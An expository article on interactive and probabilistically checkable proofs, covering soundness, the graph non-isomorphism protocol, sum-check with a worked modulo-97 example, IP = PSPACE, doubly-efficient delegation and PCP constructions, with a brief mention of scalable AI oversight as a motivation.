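# Computational soundness and evidence that cannot be faked

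## Provers, verifiers and the chance of being fooled

In theoretical computer science, a proof system is a procedure in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The verifier does not trust the prover and usually has far less computing power. A proof system is sound if a cheating prover has only a small chance of making the verifier accept a false claim, and anyone can calculate that chance beforehand. Researchers worked out the theory in the 1980s for claims about numbers, graphs and logical formulas. Cryptographers now rely on it, and some AI safety researchers hope that similar protocols will help people oversee AI systems whose work they cannot check directly.

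The general question behind the theory is what would make evidence impossible to fake. Much everyday evidence is easy to fake for anyone who knows in advance what the examiner will look at. A school that knows the exam questions can drill its pupils in the answers, and high marks are then no longer a sign that the pupils understand the subject. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 article on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them as instruments of control. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The problem arises when a measure differs from the thing it stands for and somebody has a reason to exploit the difference.

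Some fixed tests have no such gap. To prove that a large number is composite, the prover names two factors greater than 1 and the verifier multiplies them. No one can produce such factors for a prime, even with years to prepare and unlimited resources. But for many claims, no one knows a short written proof of this kind. A second remedy is a random challenge that the verifier chooses after the prover has made the claim.

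Goldreich (2007), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, explains the idea with a story. Athena says that nectar from the new silver-coated jars tastes worse than nectar from the old gold-decorated ones. Zeus orders a hundred glasses for her, each from an old or a new jar at random, and she names the source of every one correctly. If she had tasted no difference, her chance of doing so would have been 2⁻¹⁰⁰, less than one in 10³⁰. She could not have rehearsed the answers, because they were not determined until the servants poured the nectar. The calculation assumes that the glasses differ only in the taste of the nectar. If the silver jars also kept it colder, Athena could pass without tasting any difference.

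### The two conditions

To state the guarantee exactly, let L be a set of true claims of some kind, and let x be a single claim, so that "x ∈ L" means that x is true. The verifier V may toss coins but must finish in polynomial time: some fixed power of the length of x, such as its square or cube, limits the number of steps. The prover P faces no such limit. Write ⟨P, V⟩(x) = 1 if V accepts x after exchanging messages with P. Tramèr (2019), in *Lecture 3*, of a Stanford cryptography course, then requires two things of an interactive proof system:

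- Completeness: for every x ∈ L, Pr[⟨P, V⟩(x) = 1] ≥ 2/3.
- Soundness: for every x ∉ L and every prover strategy P\*, Pr[⟨P\*, V⟩(x) = 1] ≤ 1/3.

Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability. Soundness means that no prover, honest or not, can make the verifier accept a false claim except with small probability. The largest such probability is called the soundness error, and here it is at most 1/3. These constants are conventional. Goldreich requires the verifier to always accept true claims and allows a soundness error of 1/2, and repeating the protocol can make either error bound as small as one likes.

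The soundness condition fixes a false claim and then a prover strategy before taking the probability over the verifier's coins, so the bound holds for every false claim, including the worst. A detector that catches 99% of the forgeries in a test set offers no such guarantee, because its error rate applies only to that test set and a forger can look for forgeries like the 1% it missed. Theorists sometimes relax completeness but keep this soundness condition. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026), for instance, needs only a protocol that works for randomly drawn true claims, but still requires soundness for every false one.

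The prover may also know the verifier's whole procedure and design a strategy around it, but does not know how the coins will land. Soundness means that no strategy fixed before the tosses wins often. If the quantifiers were reversed, the condition would be "for most coin outcomes, no strategy succeeds", which would usually be false. Whatever Zeus's coins had shown, a strategy of reciting some particular list of a hundred answers would have won.

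*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) took the probability over the verifier's coins alone, while the journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), took it over the coins of both parties. The two definitions are equivalent for soundness, because a bound that holds for each fixed outcome of the prover's coins also holds for the average over those outcomes. In both versions the verifier has to trust only its own coins and needs to know nothing about the machine on the other side.

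If soundness is required only against prover strategies that run in polynomial time, instead of against every strategy, the guarantee is weaker and is called computational soundness. A rejection does not prove the claim false, because the prover may have been too weak to answer.

### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines, called edges. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the vertices of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles are not isomorphic, even though both have six vertices and six edges, and every vertex has exactly two neighbours.

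A prover who wants to show that two graphs are isomorphic just writes down the renaming. Showing that they are not isomorphic looks much harder. One failed renaming settles nothing, and two graphs with only 20 vertices already allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, gave a protocol that gets around the difficulty. The common input is a pair of graphs, G₁ and G₂, which the prover says are not isomorphic. One round goes as follows:

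1. The verifier secretly picks G₁ or G₂ with a coin toss, shuffles the names of its vertices at random, and sends the resulting graph H to the prover.
2. The prover replies "1" or "2", according to which graph H came from.
3. The verifier rejects if the reply is wrong.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, H is isomorphic to exactly one of them. A prover with enough computing power can find out which one and answer correctly every time. With the hexagon and the triangles, it only has to check whether H is in one piece or two.

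Now suppose that the claim is false and the graphs are isomorphic. The number of renamings that turn G₁ into H equals the number that leave G₁ unchanged. The same number of renamings turn G₂ into H, because G₂ is just G₁ under other names. Since the verifier chose its renaming uniformly, H was equally likely to arise from either graph, and the probability that the verifier started from G₁ is still 1/2 after the prover has seen H. This proves that H contains no information about the coin, whereas the corresponding claim about the nectar was an assumption. The prover can therefore only guess, even with unlimited computing power.

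One round thus has a soundness error of 1/2. The verifier repeats it with fresh coins and rejects at the first wrong answer. A cheating prover has an even chance of passing each round, whatever happened in the earlier ones, so it passes all k rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ. For 20 rounds, this is about one in a million. The rounds can also run in parallel. Goldreich and colleagues have the verifier send all the shuffled graphs in one message and receive all the answers in the next, and they prove the same bound. If an honest prover may also fail sometimes, as the 2/3 in Tramèr's definition allows, the verifier follows the majority result, and both kinds of error again fall exponentially with the number of rounds.

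Whether one in a million is small enough depends on how often a cheat may try. A prover who can start afresh 1,048,576 times, with a false claim each time, has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Cryptographers therefore require the error to be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the security parameter grows. The security parameter is a number, such as the length of a key, that users raise to increase security; the early papers use the length of the claim. A fixed 20 rounds do not give a negligible error, because 2⁻²⁰ stays the same as the parameter grows. With n rounds for parameter n, the error is 2⁻ⁿ, which is negligible. A cheat who runs in polynomial time can make only polynomially many attempts, and a negligible chance multiplied by a polynomial is still negligible.

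The example would be pointless if the verifier could easily decide alone whether two graphs are isomorphic. Babai (2018), in *Groups, Graphs, Algorithms*, noted that nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem, and that is still so, although the gap has narrowed. In November 2026 Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (2026), in *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*, proved that $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps suffice for graphs with n vertices. This bound grows faster than every polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Nor does anyone know how to write short proofs that two graphs are not isomorphic. *Group Isomorphism and the Polylogarithmic-Time Hierarchy* (2026) lists as a significant open question whether such proofs exist even for the narrower problem of telling apart two groups (algebraic structures) from their multiplication tables.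 A fast algorithm would make the prover unnecessary, but the protocol would still be sound.

### Why the verifier has to toss coins

The idea goes back to two papers that appeared independently in 1985. Goldwasser and colleagues described a traditional proof as one that can be "written down in a book" and their own kind as one that can be "explained in class", where listeners may interrupt with questions. Babai (1985), in *Trading Group Theory for Randomness*, cast the verifier as King Arthur, who tosses coins, and the prover as the wizard Merlin, whom Arthur does not trust. Babai, Fortnow and Lund later determined exactly which claims two provers can prove to a single verifier. They credit both 1985 papers with introducing interactive proofs.

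In Babai's games, Merlin sees every coin that Arthur tosses. The graph protocol above would fail under that rule, because the result of the toss is the answer the prover has to give. But Goldwasser and Sipser showed in 1986 that any claim with a secret-coin proof also has a public-coin proof, with two extra messages. In a public-coin proof, the prover can't see later tosses in advance, because the verifier makes each toss only after the prover's previous message.

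Interaction adds nothing to a written proof if the verifier tosses no coins. Goldreich explains that the prover could then predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance, leaving the verifier with a written proof to check. He also shows that a protocol with a soundness error of exactly zero works only for claims that already have short written proofs. Any protocol that proves other claims must therefore leave some chance, however small, that the verifier is fooled.

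Babai and Moran (1988) defended accepting a small chance of error with the example of a 300-digit number that passes 1,000 independent random tests for being prime. A composite number would do so with probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and they thought it safer to call such a number prime than to trust the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof then filled more than 5,000 pages. But they also saw a drawback of interactive proofs. The verifier must toss the coins, so a third party who was not there has little reason to accept the outcome, whereas any reader can check a written proof. Anybody can write down 20 shuffled graphs with 20 correct answers next to them. For protocols in which the random string comes first, Babai and Moran suggested that everyone agree on a certified source of randomness, such as the output of a Geiger counter.

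### Complexity classes and oracles

Complexity theorists sort claims by the resources needed to decide or check them. They usually treat polynomial time as "feasible". For an input of length n = 1,000, n² steps is a million steps, while 2ⁿ is a number with 302 digits.

NP is the class of claims that have a written proof of polynomial length which a verifier can check in polynomial time without flipping coins. Examples are the claims that a number is composite and that two graphs are isomorphic. coNP contains the negations of NP claims, such as that two graphs are *not* isomorphic or that no assignment of true and false satisfies a given formula. Most researchers believe that some claims in coNP have no short written proofs.

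PSPACE consists of the claims that a machine can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical one is that the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. PSPACE contains NP, because a machine can try every possible short proof in turn and erase each before writing the next. NEXP is larger still. It is defined like NP, except that the check may take exponential time and the proof may be exponentially long, so an ordinary verifier could not read all of it.

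An oracle is a black box that answers questions of a certain kind in a single step, without revealing how. Goldreich and colleagues say that the honest prover in their graph protocol could be an ordinary polynomial-time machine with access to an oracle for graph isomorphism. The word also fits sources of answers that nobody can write out as a program, such as a human judge or a laboratory experiment. A verifier can use their answers but cannot inspect how they were reached.

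## Interactive proofs that hold against any prover

The graph protocol limits a cheat's chances even if the cheat has unlimited computing power. This guarantee is called statistical soundness, which *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) contrasts with computational soundness. Telling two graphs apart is a narrow task, and theorists used to believe that interactive proofs covered little more than NP. They did not expect an interactive proof that an arbitrary logical formula has no satisfying assignment. In *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (1992), Lund, Fortnow and colleagues describe this belief and disprove it with an algebraic method that led to the sum-check protocol.

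### The sum-check protocol

Let g be a polynomial in m variables, with degree at most d in each. The prover claims that the values of g add up to C over all inputs in which every variable is 0 or 1. There are 2ᵐ such inputs, so with 100 variables the verifier would have to add about 10³⁰ values. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field F, for instance the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a prime p, where only the remainder after division by p counts. The protocol runs as follows:

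1. The prover sends a polynomial s₁(X) in one variable. An honest prover obtains it by leaving the first variable of g open and summing over all 0/1 values of the others: s₁(X) = Σ g(X, x₂, …, xₘ).
2. The verifier checks that s₁ has degree at most d and that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = C, and rejects if either check fails.
3. The verifier picks a random field element r₁ and sends it to the prover. The claim is now that the sum of g(r₁, x₂, …, xₘ) over the remaining variables equals s₁(r₁).
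4. The two repeat these steps for x₂, x₃ and so on, until a random element has replaced every variable.
5. The verifier computes g(r₁, …, rₘ) itself and accepts only if the result equals sₘ(rₘ).

An honest prover always passes, because s₁(0) and s₁(1) are the parts of the sum with x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1. Each round halves the number of terms in the claimed sum, until a single value of g remains. The verifier reads m short polynomials and evaluates g once, while the prover has to work through all 2ᵐ terms.

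### A false sum modulo 97

Let g(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + 2x₁, with arithmetic modulo 97. Its values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0, 0, 2 and 3, so their sum is 5, but a cheating prover claims it is 6.

The true polynomial for round one is g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 5X. The prover cannot send it, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5 and the verifier expects 6. Suppose the prover sends 4X + 1 instead, which passes the check because its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 5. The two polynomials are different lines, so they agree only at X = 1. If the verifier happens to pick r₁ = 1, which has probability 1/97, the claim becomes "the remaining sum is 5", which is true, and the prover can answer honestly from then on.

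Suppose the verifier picks r₁ = 10. The prover is now committed to a remaining sum of 41, but the true sum is g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 20 + 30 = 50. The true polynomial for round two is 10X + 20, and the prover again has to send a different one. One polynomial that passes the sum check is X + 20, since 20 + 21 = 41. It equals the true polynomial only at X = 0. If the verifier picks r₂ = 7, the prover's polynomial gives 27. The verifier computes g(10, 7) = 70 + 20 = 90 and rejects.

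| | Prover's version | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | 5 |
| Polynomial in round one | 4X + 1 | 5X |
| Value at r₁ = 10 | 41 | 50 |
| Polynomial in round two | X + 20 | 10X + 20 |
| Value at r₂ = 7 | 27 | 90 |

The verifier accepts this prover's false claim if r₁ = 1, or if r₁ ≠ 1 and r₂ is the one point of agreement in round two. The probability is 1/97 + (96/97)(1/97), or about 2.05%, just under the general bound of 2/97.

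The verifier must check the polynomial's degree, because otherwise the prover could open with 5X + 1 − X⁹⁶. By Fermat's little theorem, X⁹⁶ equals 1 modulo 97 unless X is 0, so this polynomial takes the value 1 at X = 0 and agrees with 5X everywhere else. It passes the sum check for the false total 6, and the prover gets away with the lie in round one with probability 96/97.

### The error bound

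The general bound rests on the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. Let f be a polynomial over a finite field F that is not identically zero, and let D be its total degree, meaning the largest sum of exponents in any of its terms. For a point (r₁, …, rₘ) chosen uniformly at random from Fᵐ, the lemma states that

Pr[f(r₁, …, rₘ) = 0] ≤ D/|F|.

Sum-check uses only the one-variable case, which Wu proves in the lecture notes *The sum-check protocol* by counting roots. Every root r of a polynomial contributes a factor X − r, so a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. Two different polynomials of degree at most d therefore agree on at most d elements of the field, because their difference is zero wherever they agree. A check at a random point will thus almost always detect a difference between two low-degree polynomials, whereas it would almost always miss a difference in a single entry between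 two arbitrary lists of numbers.

Suppose that the claim at the start of some round is false. The true polynomial would fail the sum check, so the prover must send a different one or lose at once. The verifier then picks a random element, and the two polynomials agree there with probability at most d/|F|. Otherwise the claim for the next round is false as well. Over m rounds, the chance that a false claim ever turns into a true one is at most the sum of the chances in the individual rounds:

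soundness error ≤ m·d/|F|.

If it never happens, the verifier catches the lie by evaluating g itself. The argument does not depend on how long the prover has computed. A prover with unlimited computing power can choose the points of agreement, as in the example, but cannot create more than d of them.

In the example, m = 2 and d = 1. The same protocol over a field of about 2¹²⁸ elements has an error of at most 2/2¹²⁸, or about 6 × 10⁻³⁹. A cheating prover who tried 10¹⁸ times would have less than one chance in 10²⁰ of succeeding even once. The larger field adds little work for the verifier, because each element is only 128 bits long. The Archive of Formal Proofs, a library of formalized mathematics, contains a computer-checked version of the argument, and *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) builds on the theorem proved there.

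### Turning formulas into polynomials

To use sum-check for a claim in logic, one has to turn the claim into a sum. The technique for doing this is called arithmetization. It writes true as 1 and false as 0 and translates a formula piece by piece:

- NOT a becomes 1 − a.
- a AND b becomes ab.
- a OR b becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

The formula "(x OR y) AND NOT x", for example, becomes the polynomial (x + y − xy)(1 − x). It equals 1 at x = 0, y = 1, the only assignment that makes the formula true, and 0 at the other three assignments. The polynomial can also be evaluated at numbers other than 0 and 1. At x = 3, y = 5 it equals 14, which has no logical meaning, but the verifier can compute it just as easily. Sum-check draws its random challenges from these extra points.

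The sum of the polynomial over all 0/1 inputs is the number of satisfying assignments. To prove that a formula has none, the prover runs sum-check with a claimed total of 0. For a formula with n variables, the modulus must exceed 2ⁿ so that a nonzero count cannot reduce to 0, as a count of 97 would modulo 97. If a formula has 100 variables and mentions variables 300 times in all, its polynomial has degree at most 300. With a prime modulus near 2¹²⁸, the soundness error is then at most 100 × 300/2¹²⁸, which is below 10⁻³⁴.

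Lund and colleagues originally used a different method, based on the permanent of a matrix. For a table of zeros and ones that records which of N boys and N girls are willing to dance together, the permanent is the number of ways to pair everybody off. The verifier breaks a claim about an N × N matrix into claims about smaller matrices and then merges these two at a time. To merge claims about matrices C and D, the prover sends the permanent of C + x(D − C) as a polynomial in x. The verifier checks that the polynomial matches the two claims at x = 0 and x = 1, then picks a random x and continues with the single claim about the resulting matrix. The probability of accepting a false claim is below N³/p for a prime p larger than N!, so for a 20 × 20 matrix it is below 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Leslie Valiant had already shown that every problem of counting the solutions to an NP problem reduces to computing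 permanents. Babai and Fortnow, and independently Shamir, then removed the need for this reduction by arithmetizing formulas directly.

### IP = PSPACE

IP is the class of all claims that have interactive proofs. Adi Shamir proved that it equals PSPACE.

One half of the theorem is fairly easy to prove. A machine with polynomial memory can work through every possible conversation between prover and verifier, one branch at a time. It takes the average over outcomes wherever the verifier tosses coins and the maximum wherever the prover chooses a message. The result is the best success rate any prover can reach, which settles whether the claim is true.

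The other half requires an interactive proof for quantified formulas such as "there is an x₁ such that for all x₂ there is an x₃ such that φ". Such a formula describes a game in which one player tries to make φ true and the other tries to make it false, and a polynomial-time procedure can rewrite any claim in PSPACE in this form. Arithmetization extends to the quantifiers by replacing "for all x, P" with P(0)·P(1) and "there is an x such that P" with 1 − (1 − P(0))(1 − P(1)).

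Each quantifier multiplies two polynomials in the remaining variables, which can double their degree. After 100 quantifiers the degree could reach 2¹⁰⁰ or more, and the prover could not write the polynomial down. But the truth of the formula depends only on the values at 0 and 1, where x² = x. One can therefore replace P, as a function of x, with the line (1 − x)P(0) + xP(1). For example, x³ + 2x² becomes 3x.

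The verifier has to check this replacement too. Suppose the current claim is that the straight-line version equals v at x = α. The prover sends Q(x), the polynomial before the replacement, with the other variables fixed. The verifier checks that (1 − α)Q(0) + αQ(1) = v, picks a fresh random β, and continues with the claimed value Q(β). A false claim goes undetected only if the prover's Q and the true one agree at β, so the root-counting argument applies again. Repeating this for every open variable after each quantifier takes about n²/2 extra rounds for n variables and keeps all the degrees low. Lund and colleagues credit Alexander Shen with this step. Shamir had used dummy variables to keep the degree down.

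The theorem needs both random coins and a growing number of rounds. Tramèr notes that if the prover sends one message and the verifier then tosses coins to check it, the class of provable claims is probably no larger than NP. A fixed number of rounds is probably not enough either. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos showed that if it were enough for every claim in coNP, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of ever larger classes built on NP, would collapse to one of its lowest levels, which few theorists expect.

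### Provers that do a feasible amount of work

Shamir's prover is impractical. For a computation that uses S cells of memory, *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) puts the prover's running time at 2^(c·S log S) or more, for some constant c, which can vastly exceed the time the computation takes. Someone who rents a server to run a long calculation wants a proof that the server can produce in a reasonable time. In a doubly-efficient proof, the honest prover's work is polynomial in the work of the original computation, and the verifier does far less. The proof must still be sound against dishonest provers with unlimited computing power.

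Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, the full version of a 2008 paper, gave such a proof for computations that split into few parallel steps. They describe a computation as a circuit, a network of addition and multiplication gates arranged in layers, with the inputs at the bottom and the output at the top. Their protocol works downward from the output:

1. A low-degree polynomial encodes the values of all gates in a layer. For two gates with values 3 and 8, the polynomial could be 3 + 5X, which gives 3 at X = 0 and 8 at X = 1. Changing the 8 to a 9 gives 3 + 6X, which differs from it everywhere except at 0.
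2. Let V be the polynomial for the layer below. The value of a gate g is the sum, over all pairs (k, ℓ) of gates in that layer, of add(g, k, ℓ)·(V(k) + V(ℓ)) + mult(g, k, ℓ)·V(k)·V(ℓ). Here add(g, k, ℓ) is 1 if g adds the outputs of k and ℓ, and 0 otherwise. The function mult does the same for multiplication.
3. The verifier cannot compute this sum, so the two parties run sum-check on it. That leaves claims about V at two random points.
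4. The prover sends the values of V along the line through these points as a polynomial in one variable. The verifier checks both ends and picks a random point on the line, much as in the protocol for the permanent. One claim about the layer below remains.
5. At the bottom, the claim concerns the encoding of the input, which the verifier knows and can evaluate alone.

For a circuit with S gates, d layers and n inputs, the prover's time is polynomial in S, and the verifier's time is n times a polynomial in d and log S. A circuit with a trillion gates has a log S of only about 40, so the number of layers affects the verifier's time much more than the number of gates. If each step of a calculation depends on the one before, d is nearly as large as S and the verifier saves no time.

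The verifier must also know how the gates connect without reading the whole circuit. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum therefore require that a machine with memory only logarithmic in the circuit's size can generate the circuit's description. The verifier then asks the prover for the wiring information it needs and a proof that this information is correct.

Later work extended doubly-efficient proofs to longer computations that run in polynomial memory but need not be parallel. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues reached running times of n^{O(log n)}. Their prover supplies the contents of the machine's memory at intermediate moments, which divides a long computation into many short stretches. If the result is wrong, at least one stretch is wrong, but spot checks among thousands would probably miss it. The prover must therefore first send checksums of the whole table of intermediate states. When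 the result is wrong, either no table close to the true one matches the checksums, or exactly one does and it contains a false stretch. In the second case, running the same protocol on the shorter stretches produces a condition that this table fails. In both cases, the true table is far from meeting all the verifier's conditions, and a check that reads only a few rows can detect that.

For a computation with T steps and S cells of memory, the verifier's time is polynomial in S and 2^{√(log T)}. If T is n^{log n}, the second term is n. But PSPACE also contains computations that take exponential time, and if T is 2ⁿ, the term is 2^{√n}, which is not polynomial in n. A fully doubly-efficient version of Shamir's theorem is therefore still missing.

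### What the guarantee still assumes

None of these proofs relies on an unproven hardness assumption, but they do assume that the prover cannot predict the verifier's coins. If the prover in the example knew in advance that r₁ would be 10, it could send 56X + 72. Modulo 97, this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, as the false claim requires, and its value at 10 is 50, which is the true remaining sum. The prover could then answer honestly for the rest of the proof, and the verifier would accept the false claim. For the same reason, the verifier must not send all its random elements at once, although it can send all its shuffled graphs at once in the graph protocol. A similar restriction applies to Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol when the circuit has no short description. The verifier evaluates the wiring at random points before it knows the input, and it may use these values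 for only one proof.

The argument by counting roots also assumes exact arithmetic. Scientific software and neural networks usually work with rounded numbers, so a verifier of such computations has to tolerate small discrepancies. But a nonzero polynomial can be close to zero at far more points than it has roots, and a cheat can shrink an error a little in every round. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues) presents a version in which the chance of catching a false sum rises with the size of the error. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) extends this to whole circuits. Its verifier always accepts an honest prover whose output is within a small distance Δ₀ of the exact result, and rejects with high probability if the output is off by more than a larger distance Δ. There is no guarantee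 for errors in between. The protocol remains sound against provers with unlimited computing power.

Finally, the verifier must be able to evaluate the polynomial at the end. Every earlier check only compares the prover's messages with one another, and a cheating prover can always find polynomials that pass. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) includes a small example modulo 7 in which a false polynomial passes every round's checks and only the final evaluation exposes it. A verifier who has the formula or the circuit's input can do this evaluation alone. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a protocol for proving how a language model was trained, the polynomial depends on data that only the prover holds, so sum-check leaves claims that must be proved by other methods. If a computation consults an oracle, the verifier generally can't do the final evaluation, because it needs the value of a polynomial at random field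 elements and the oracle answers only ordinary questions.

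## Proofs that can be checked by reading a few places

A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is a written proof in a format that lets a verifier expose a false claim with a fixed probability by reading only a few random places. The prover finishes the proof before the verifier looks at it, whereas in an interactive proof the verifier can ask a new question after each answer.

A PCP verifier runs in polynomial time. It tosses r coins, uses them to choose q positions in the proof, reads the bits there, and accepts or rejects. A set L of true claims belongs to the class PCP(r, q) if some verifier of this kind meets two conditions:

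- Completeness: for every x ∈ L, there is a proof π that the verifier accepts with probability 1.
- Soundness: for every x ∉ L and every string π, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/2.

The PCP theorem, proved in 1992, states that NP = PCP(O(log n), O(1)) for claims of length n. This means that every claim with a short ordinary proof also has a polynomial-length proof that a verifier can check by reading a constant number of bits. Arora's *How NP Got a New Definition* gives the example of a proof that fills several thousand pages. After a computer rewrites it, a reader who examines 300 bits will accept an incorrect proof with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The original must be in a formal language because the rewriting is mechanical.

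The number of coins limits the length of the proof. With r coins there are only 2ʳ outcomes, so a verifier that makes q queries, all chosen in advance, can read at most q·2ʳ different positions. This bound is polynomial in n when r is logarithmic in n. The verifier could also go through all the outcomes instead of tossing coins. But a verifier that tosses no coins and reads only a constant number of bits gains nothing from the proof, because it could try every combination of those bits itself.

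### How one error spreads

Ordinary proofs cannot be checked reliably by reading a few places. If one line in 10,000 is wrong, a reader who checks 10 random lines has a 0.1% chance of finding it, and needs to check about 9,400 lines for a 94% chance. Arora points out that demanding many copies of the bad line does not help, because the prover writes the proof and can leave the copies out.

The verifier can catch errors more often by checking random sums of equations. Any claim in NP can take the form "this system of quadratic equations has a solution", where the unknowns are 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose there are 10,000 equations and the prover's solution violates just one. Checking one equation at random would catch the error with probability 1/10,000. Instead, the verifier tosses a coin for each equation and adds up the equations whose coins come up heads. The solution violates the sum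 exactly when the sum includes the bad equation, which happens half the time. If the solution violates several equations, the chance is still 1/2, because the coin for the last of them decides whether the errors cancel.

To check a random sum, the verifier needs its value at the prover's solution. The prover can write down all such values beforehand. For linear expressions, the resulting table is called the Hadamard code. If the solution is τ = (τ₁, …, τₙ), the entry at position x is T(x) = τ₁x₁ + … + τₙxₙ. With three unknowns, the tables for the solutions 101 and 100 are:

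| Position x | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table for 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Table for 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The solutions differ in one of their three bits, and their tables differ in four of their eight entries. Any two different solutions give tables that differ in exactly half of their entries.

### The linearity test

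A cheating prover need not write a proper table of this kind, so the verifier has to test for that as well. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a test that reads three entries:

1. Pick two positions x and y at random.
2. Read T(x), T(y) and T(x + y), where x + y is the bit-by-bit sum without carrying.
3. Accept if T(x) + T(y) = T(x + y).

A proper table is a linear function and always passes. The useful fact is the converse, that a table which usually passes must be close to a linear function. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, gives a short proof. For each linear function L, let c(L) be the fraction of entries where T agrees with L minus the fraction where it disagrees. The squares of these numbers, over all 2ⁿ linear functions, add up to 1, and the test accepts with probability

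1/2 + 1/2 · Σ c(L)³.

The sum of the cubes is at most the largest c(L) times the sum of the squares, and hence at most the largest c(L). So if the test accepts with probability at least 1 − ε, some c(L) is at least 1 − 2ε, and T differs from that L in at most a fraction ε of its entries.

Changing the last entry of the table for 101 from 0 to 1 makes the test fail for 18 of the 64 choices of x and y, or 28%. In a table with a billion entries, the test would probably miss a single wrong entry, but that entry would also do little harm. To find the correct value at position x, the verifier picks a random y and computes T(y) + T(x + y). Positions y and x + y are each uniformly random, so if a fraction ε of the table is wrong, the result is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε. This works for every x, even if the entry at x is wrong.

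### A complete proof, and its length

A PCP for quadratic equations consists of two tables. T₁ holds the values of all linear expressions in the unknowns, and T₂ the values of all sums of products τᵢτⱼ. The verifier makes three kinds of check:

1. It runs the linearity test on both tables.
2. It checks that T₂ really contains products of the values in T₁. It picks random r and s and compares T₁(r)·T₁(s) with the entry of T₂ for the sum of all rᵢsⱼτᵢτⱼ.
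3. It adds up a random selection of the equations and looks up the value of the sum in T₂.

For the last two checks, it reads T₂ indirectly, at two random positions, as described above. If T₂ encodes anything other than the right products, at least a quarter of all possible checks of the second kind fail, minus a small allowance for stray errors in the tables. Ten independent checks then catch the wrong products with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The reader of the ordinary proof, who also made ten checks, had a 0.1% chance of catching the error.

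This proof is very long because T₂ has 2 to the power n² entries, or about 10³⁰ for ten unknowns. The original proof of the PCP theorem avoids this by encoding the solution with low-degree polynomials, like those in sum-check. The encoded proof has polynomial length, but the verifier has to read more than a constant number of bits. A second PCP, of the quadratic kind, then proves that the first verifier would have accepted those bits. This claim is so small that even with an exponentially long table for it, the whole proof stays polynomial in length.

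Irit Dinur later found a different proof. It starts from a list of constraints, each on two variables, of which perhaps only one in 10,000 fails. Each round replaces them with new constraints that combine the old ones along short random walks. This at least doubles the fraction that fail, up to a fixed limit, while the list grows only by a constant factor. A logarithmic number of rounds is enough to reach that limit.

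Today's PCPs are not much longer than the computations they describe. Gay and Jeronimo (2026), in *Constant-Query PCPs of length O(n log n) for Circuit-SAT*, reached a length of O(n log n) bits for a circuit with n gates and wires, where earlier constructions needed n times a higher power of log n. Their prover adds more encoded tables, linked by algebraic identities. If a single gate is wrong, either an identity fails or a constant fraction of the entries in the combined tables are wrong. The log n factor comes from describing how the wires connect the gates. Nobody knows whether a length of O(n) is possible. Bafna, Minzer and Vyas (2024), in *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX*, constructed proofs of nearly linear length in which the verifier reads just two symbols from a larger alphabet and the soundness error is an arbitrarily small constant.

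### A prover who rewrites the proof

The soundness condition covers every string π, but π must be fixed before the verifier tosses its coins. Suppose instead that the prover keeps the tables and sees all the positions the verifier asks about before answering. It can then answer 0 to every question but one. All the linearity tests pass, because 0 + 0 = 0, and so do the comparisons of products. For the random sum of equations, the verifier adds two entries of T₂ and checks that the sum is some value b, so the prover answers b for one and 0 for the other. Unless two of the positions coincide, the verifier, following the same procedure as before, accepts a system that has no solution. Checking more places does not help, because the prover can invent suitable answers for those too.

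*Sublinear-Time Computation in the Presence of Online Erasures* (Kalemaj, Raskhodnikova and Varma, 2021) studies a weaker adversary, who may erase up to t entries after each answer, as a suspect might destroy records once investigators have asked for the first file. This adversary can defeat the linearity test by waiting until the verifier has read T(x) and T(y), then erasing T(x + y). To prevent this, the verifier first reads a reserve of random entries, then reads the entry at the sum of a random even-sized subset of their positions. There are too many such sums for the adversary to erase them all, and the number of reads grows only with log t. *Property Testing with Online Adversaries* (2023) presents a simpler test that also works when the adversary falsifies entries instead of erasing them.

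Some properties, such as being sorted, have no such remedy. In the sequence 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, …, every number is out of order with exactly one other. If an adversary erases that other number as soon as the verifier reads the first, the verifier never sees a pair in the wrong order. Kalemaj and colleagues proved that no test for sorted sequences works in general against an adversary who erases even one entry after each read.

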